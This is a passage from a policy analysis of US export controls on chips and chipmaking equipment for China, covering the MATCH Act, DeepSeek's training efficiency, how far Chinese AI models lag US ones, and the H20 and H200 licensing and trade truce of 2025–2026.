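Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers that produce DUV light wear out, and they usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or Japan's Gigaphoton. RSLaser of Beijing might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. Nobody outside the factories knows how long their stocks of parts would last, so the claim that production would collapse within a year is a guess. A gradual loss of precision and operating time seems more likely, and at the limits of DUV even a small loss of precision would hurt yields.

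### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. As introduced, it would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China and name five Chinese companies in law, including SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules on sales and servicing. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that if they did not, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to the allies' companies. A president could not undo these controls without Congress, whereas BIS can change its own rules at any time.

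The Dutch government opposes the bill. It argues that each country should decide its own export controls, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington in the second week of December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on restrictions together. China still accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

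The Dutch objection has a precedent. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told them to carry on. Reagan gave up within months. ChinaTalk thinks allies would resist less this time, because the pipeline concerned Europe's energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of a few companies. Those companies also need American components, which gives Washington more leverage than Reagan had. The act could still hurt the United States later if foreign toolmakers start designing American parts out of their machines.

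Negotiators put a softer version of the MATCH Act into the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says this version would still require a ban on using US technology in several critical tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If the bill passes, the provision's effect will depend heavily on how strictly the administration enforces it against Dutch and Japanese companies.

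### Whether equipment controls backfire

Supporters of equipment controls often rank them above controls on chips. A chip adds a fixed amount of compute and is out of date in a few years, while a lithography machine can print chips for decades, so China loses far more compute when it is denied a machine than when it is denied a chip. The history of EUV supports this argument. More than seven years after the Dutch licence lapsed, China has no EUV machine in production, and SMIC is making phone chips that trail TSMC's by several years.

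Equipment controls reduce the supply of compute slowly, while a ban on chip sales reduces it at once. SMIC built its 7 nm processes largely with machines it already had, and the allied rules arrived late enough for Chinese companies to stock up on equipment. HBM controls fall between the two in speed, because they limited Huawei's production as soon as its stockpile of memory began to run down. Equipment controls and chip bans also depend on each other, since China's difficulty in making AI chips would matter much less if it could buy all it wanted from Nvidia.

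ASML argues the opposite, that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is real. The bans on ZTE and Huawei had already given Chinese companies a reason to buy at home, and toolmakers earn revenue from these customers and also improve their machines by working with them.

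Sales figures only partly support the argument. Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, grew by about 60% in 2021, before the broad equipment controls, then by 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. The controls did not start this growth, though they may have kept it high as the company got bigger.

The risk also differs by type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level advanced chips require, though Chinese companies could not quickly make enough of them. A wider ban on foreign versions would give those companies customers they are nearly ready to serve. Chinese companies have no lithography machines close to ASML's best DUV models, and new orders would not soon change that. A ban limited to lithography machines and their parts would therefore hurt China the most and help its toolmakers the least.

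## DeepSeek and the effect of fewer chips on Chinese AI, 2023–2026

The controls on chips, memory and machines are based on the assumption that an AI developer with fewer chips will build worse models. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, put that assumption in doubt in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1, at a much lower training cost. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

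### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek made R1 by training an earlier model, V3, further. Most of the figures in the debate come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives the compute:

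6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of a 10^26 run. The main training stage used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is roughly 35% of the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so it reached only about 17% of that peak. V3 was cheap mainly because it needed few operations for a model of its quality, not because DeepSeek got unusual speed out of its chips.

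Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. That is what a company would pay to rent the chips for the final run if it already knew exactly what to do. It comes to about $2,700 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H800.

DeepSeek's paper states that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the work on an early R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used in V3's last training stage. At the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took only 12% and 23% of research compute spending. If V3's final run was a similar share, DeepSeek spent roughly $24–46 million on research compute for the model. That is still little by American standards, but many people compared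 the $5.6 million for the final run alone with US companies' entire budgets.

A fairer comparison is between the training compute of individual models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including the compute for V3, and that o1 took 4 × 10^25, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. On those estimates, DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's model a few months later with a tenth of the compute.

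### Four methods and the limits they eased

The biggest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of many small networks, called experts, and for each token the model uses eight selected experts in each layer, alongside one or more that it always uses. Using all 671 billion parameters for each token would take 18 times as much arithmetic. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design to a Google translation model from 2020 and notes that the Mixtral model used it in January 2024.

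A drawback of this design is that chips have to keep sending tokens to each other, because a token's experts are often on different chips. DeepSeek found that its chips would spend about as long communicating as calculating, which is a problem when the links between chips have been deliberately slowed.

DeepSeek's engineers responded by writing custom communication code. Chips in the same server could exchange about 160 gigabytes per second (GB/s), but the network between servers carried only 50 GB/s. The engineers therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers, sent it once to each server, and used the faster internal links to pass it on. They also scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch of text while data for another was in transit. As a result, chips spent almost no time waiting for data, but handling the communication took up 20 of the 132 processing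 blocks on each chip. Some of this work would have been necessary with H100s as well, because the export rule had slowed only the links inside a server.

The 8-bit arithmetic saved memory and network traffic as well as time. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one very large number in a grid can wipe out the detail in the rest. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling the numbers in small groups. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so its engineers moved the running totals to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

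The fourth method, compressed attention memory, mainly helps when people use the model. As a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token and reads that data to produce each new token. DeepSeek's models store a compact version and rebuild the rest when needed, so a chip can serve more users or longer conversations.

| Method | What it saved | Had the 2022 export rule made this scarcer on the H800? |
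|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No, the H800 had the H100's speed |
| Custom communication code | Time spent waiting for links | Yes, within each server |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Arithmetic, memory and link traffic | Only the links |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory when running the model | No |

Only the communication code directly addressed the H800's reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth. The other methods would help any company that pays for chips, though a company that cannot buy more has a stronger reason to develop them.

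### Did the controls fail?

One reading of V3 and R1 is that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient, so the controls failed or even backfired. A shortage could plausibly have this effect because, as Epoch AI points out, a company short of compute has good reason to take a risk on unusual methods that might save a lot of it. A company whose training runs are many times larger loses much more when such a method fails, so it may keep to methods it knows.

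Supporters of the controls argue that American companies can adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods, since DeepSeek published them, and that a company with ten times as many chips would keep that advantage. They also point out that V3 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence only until 23 October 2023, when the US government brought the new licence requirement for that chip into force early. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was weak, but poor evidence about the rules that replaced it.

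DeepSeek's own statements fit the second reading better. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this by using more compute for training.

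The two readings differ on whether efficiency helps the side with fewer chips more than the side with many. Epoch AI looked at three ways it could.

The first is for the smaller company to invent better methods faster. Epoch AI doubts this, because testing new methods takes a lot of compute and some of them help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

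The second is copying. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute. But copying takes time, because a company that learns a method still has to spend months training its own model. Chinese and American companies can also copy each other, and this works best when a company such as DeepSeek publishes its methods in full.

The third way is to train on the answers of a stronger model, which the industry loosely calls distillation. This does favour a lab that is behind. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's answers, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest on which R1 scored 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so the method has limits. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one.

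### How far behind Chinese models are

If the second reading is right, Chinese models should still trail American ones, and they do. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of ability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four months to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result by a different method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. Each 200-point increase on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were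 about 12 times as good.

DeepSeek's own account is more favourable. The V4 report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts its reasoning about three to six months behind the best models. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
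| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4 is close on well-known public tests but far behind on tests whose questions DeepSeek could not have seen. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests. V4 may also be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks, which would be hard to see on the public tests because several of them are nearly solved. CAISI is part of the government that imposed the controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

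The same problem affects the claim that the two countries are almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). A few percentage points can be a small difference on one test and many months of progress on another, so lags in time are easier to interpret.

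Another Epoch AI series shows a shorter lag: since January 2026, the best open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The series compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. The Chinese lag on this index has probably been below its long-run average this year.

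A lag of seven or eight months is shorter than a tenfold shortage of compute would suggest. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute today has what the leader had about 17 months ago (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). It also has newer methods than the leader had then. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and everyone gets them at once, the expected lag falls to about ten months (log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years). On the same assumptions, an eight-month lag corresponds to a sixfold shortage. This crude calculation suggests that Chinese companies have made up part of their disadvantage but are still held back by the rest.

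### V4 and Huawei's chips

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, leading models' training compute would have grown more than eightfold in the roughly 16 months between the two releases. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is about 50 times the V4 Pro figure, although Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

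DeepSeek put much of its effort into reducing the cost of running V4. With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest comparable US model, on five of seven tests.

V4 also shows DeepSeek preparing for fewer Nvidia chips. The company tested its new communication code on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reports that the code ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional versions. This is evidence that V4 can run well on Huawei's chips, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without errors. The version of the code that DeepSeek released publicly is for Nvidia's chips.

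If Chinese companies can run models for their customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, they can save their Nvidia chips for training. How much this helps depends on how many Ascends Huawei can make, and memory supply has limited production the most.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, posed the strongest challenge to the idea of a lasting American lead. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3*. If Moonshot used as much training text as DeepSeek did for V4, training K3 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as V4.

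Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had then been out for about five weeks, on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot said that K3 was weaker overall than both. K3 was still a big step from November 2025, when CAISI found Moonshot's K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

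K3 did much worse at hacking, which Moonshot had less reason to optimise for. The UK and US governments' AI institutes tested it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The best earlier open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, reached step 11. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness. A model trained on another's answers improves most in the areas those answers cover, and US companies try to stop their models from giving detailed help with hacking.

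K3 would be powerful evidence against the controls if Moonshot had built it with only the chips that the rules allow. But the US government accuses Moonshot of buying systems with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips and renting more computing power abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November Bloomberg reported a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, based on documents that Moonshot disputes (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If the accusations are true, K3 shows that developers can get around the controls, but not that they can do without the chips. Moonshot was also reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips for a larger successor, K4, which suggests that it had not found a substitute (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia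 Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

### Rationing at Chinese companies

Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. It said in a notice that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of what its cluster could handle, according to *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 雷达财经. Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers and promised to reopen sales as new capacity arrived.

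The model's size made the problem worse. K3 stores each parameter in 4 bits, so one copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Storing it takes at least 15 of Nvidia's H20s, and users' conversations need additional memory.

Other Chinese companies have also struggled to meet demand. In January 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, cut daily sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their previous level, because a new model had attracted more users than the company could serve. In April, services at MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai were all overloaded. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

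A popular product can outgrow its computing power anywhere, so rationing does not prove that export controls caused the shortage. Anthropic has had to schedule training around its busiest hours, and 雷达财经 describes the shortage as a worldwide constraint. But an American company short of chips can order more of the best ones and wait, while a Chinese company has to look for Huawei chips, older or weaker Nvidia models, or chips obtained illegally. Turning customers away in the meantime also loses it revenue that could have paid for research.

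### Other causes of the lag

Even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted, many could not afford as many as their American rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Some of that difference is due to the controls, since companies don't budget for chips they can't buy, but much of it is because American companies have raised far more money. Chip supply is a more likely bottleneck for Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much richer, and for DeepSeek, if Liang's account is right.

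American companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Differences in data are harder to judge, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4, so it does not seem to be short of text.

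Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which are its competitors, of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, when about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for China's rapid progress and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). US agencies have made the same charge against six Chinese firms, though analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say that distillation is not the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

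The timing of the controls does not show whether they affected China's lag in AI either. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first China-wide chip rule, so it does not measure the lag before that rule. The controls also took effect gradually, because Chinese companies kept the chips they already had and could buy H800s for another year.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a causal study. It measures how often programmers made their own copies of public language-model projects around major US policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 a week per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, and the difference was largest around the export controls. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and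 running them more efficiently. This supports the claim that scarcity encouraged efficiency, but the study finds only an association, and new models or Chinese government policy could have contributed. The study also measures what researchers worked on, so it cannot show how much better Chinese models would have been with more chips.

The effect of chip restrictions is hard to isolate in late 2026 because two things changed at once. In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in new models from Z.ai and DeepSeek to both. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also cites the immaturity of Chinese chips and their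 software, and reports that the lag could reach nine months, only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI measured in the spring.

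## The H20, the H200 and the trade truce, 2025–2026

In 2024 the H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it now needed a licence for the chip. BIS imposed the requirement without changing its published performance limits, citing the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also applied to any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the 2023 limits had restricted.

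Eight months later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip almost seven times as fast as the H20. By then, chip controls had become part of a trade bargain that also covered tariffs and rare-earth metals.

### The H20 ban and the 15% share

Customers outside China could buy much faster chips than the H20, so Nvidia's unsold stock and the parts it had promised to buy lost most of their value. The company took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, less than the $5.5 billion it had warned of, because it was able to reuse some materials. It had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

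The ban lasted three months. In July, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 had been part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. He also said that the sales were meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while the United States kept its better chips.

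In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement had a weak legal basis, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

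In the end there was very little revenue to share. Members of the US Congress had recently proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, and on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials then asked companies to justify their H20 orders and discouraged them from using the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior officials in Beijing. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

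Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when its total revenue was $57 billion, according to the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The large orders it had hoped for "never materialized". A 15% share of that $50 million would have been $7.5 million.

### The affiliates rule and China's minerals

On 29 September 2025 BIS made a much broader change to its lists of restricted companies. The new "affiliates rule" extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies together owned at least half of, directly or indirectly. For example, the rule covered a supplier if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%.

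The rule moved much of the work of identifying subsidiaries from BIS to exporters, because BIS no longer had to find each one and vote to list it. An exporter that knew a company had a listed owner, but not the size of the owner's stake, had to find out or apply for a licence. The rule also stopped listed firms from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, though a listed company could still free a subsidiary from the rule by selling its stake down to 49%.

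China's commerce ministry responded on 9 October by announcing its own controls on foreign-made goods. Companies abroad would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the products' value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for the machines that make them. The rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. The threat was serious because China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and the motors in chip-making machines need rare-earth magnets.

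China had used minerals this way before. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and it banned exports of both to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium.

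Trump answered the October controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

### The truce and its extension

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures. Trump said they had also discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

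| Measure | Imposed by | First suspension ran until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 |

The older controls stayed in place. Companies on the Entity List remained on it, and Chinese exporters still needed licences for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths that China had restricted in April 2025. China could therefore still slow deliveries to particular American firms without formally breaking the truce.

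On 9 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its part of the truce by two months. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended through 10 January 2027. BIS did not explain why it chose two months when the first suspension had lasted a year, and the notice does not mention any matching step by China. Unless BIS acts again, exporters will have to start tracing their customers' owners in January.

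The truce also seems to have affected controls it did not cover. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had held off on adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department had not listed any Chinese company since October, the longest gap in over a decade. He said Trump had made export controls a bargaining chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that it was important to enforce the existing list, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

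The case for the bargain is that American industry could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths, and a long cut-off would have hurt car makers and arms manufacturers as well as chip companies. But the bargain also gave China evidence that mineral controls can stop an American technology rule within weeks.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same as the H100's and 6.7 times the H20's.

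The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The table compares these limits with Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications.

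| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

BIS probably chose the first ceiling to fit AMD's chip, which is less than 1% below it. The second ceiling limits memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had been free to increase when it designed the H20.

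The exporter also has to meet conditions on supply, volume, testing and customers:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
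- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's specifications.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and the checks it makes on its own customers. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, who may not have remote access to them either.

BIS measures the volume cap in total TPP, counting shipments from the product's American launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers in that time, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Past sales count towards the allowance, but the allowance will hardly grow now that American buyers want newer chips. The cap also makes it very hard to sell another chip like the H20, because a chip designed only for China would have no American sales and so no allowance. BIS limited the new policy to chips already on sale in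 the United States when it published the rule, which has the same effect.

The supply condition would be hard to meet if BIS applied it strictly. It protects orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, and Nvidia's customers were waiting for newer models throughout 2026. TSMC also makes the H200 on the same family of manufacturing processes as Blackwell. Since BIS granted licences, it must have accepted either that long waits were normal or that H200 production would not delay newer chips.

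The checks on customers are harder to enforce. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out its H200s may not share the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on them with anyone the exporter did not disclose in the licence application. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications, but it has little power to inspect a data centre in China.

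### How the tariff collects the government's share

The government collects the 25% payment on imports, which avoids the main legal problem with the 15% share of H20 revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could normally ship it from there to a customer elsewhere in Asia. But BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from abroad. Only chips exported from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States first.

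On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200, with exemptions for chips used in American data centres and for several other domestic uses. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China, which enter the United States to go to the laboratory and then leave again. A court might still consider whether this is in effect an export tax, but companies that want more licences have little reason to sue. Nvidia bears a risk because it owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States, before Chinese customs officers decide whether to admit them.

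### Licences without deliveries

In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities told their officers that H200s could not enter the country. Nvidia had sold none in China by late February. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to AsiaOne.

In mid-July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". The latest companies to get US approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips included a unit of ZTE, which the Commerce Department had nearly put out of business in 2018. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. The delay therefore came mainly from Beijing.

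China loosened its block during the summer. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity for them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the US permission could cover deliveries there. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need up to about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling.

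Nvidia's accounts show that the sales were uneven. H200s made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the chips it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the first half of its financial year. In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

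At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000–96,000 chips. That is less than 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but it is a lot for one or two developers. At 40% of peak speed, 80,000 H200s could do the estimated training computation for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about three and a half days. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million.

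On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, said that the company's forecast included no more licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia had made the same assumption in August, so the forecast alone would be weak evidence that sales had ended, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that shipments had stopped too. BIS had just restricted remote access to advanced chips in third countries, and Nvidia set up a board committee on national security on the day of Kress's announcement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

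Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), does not mention any plan to resume H200 sales. The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could still apply for licences. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Congress may use the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the defence bill, to make approvals harder to get, and that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

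### The case for keeping China dependent

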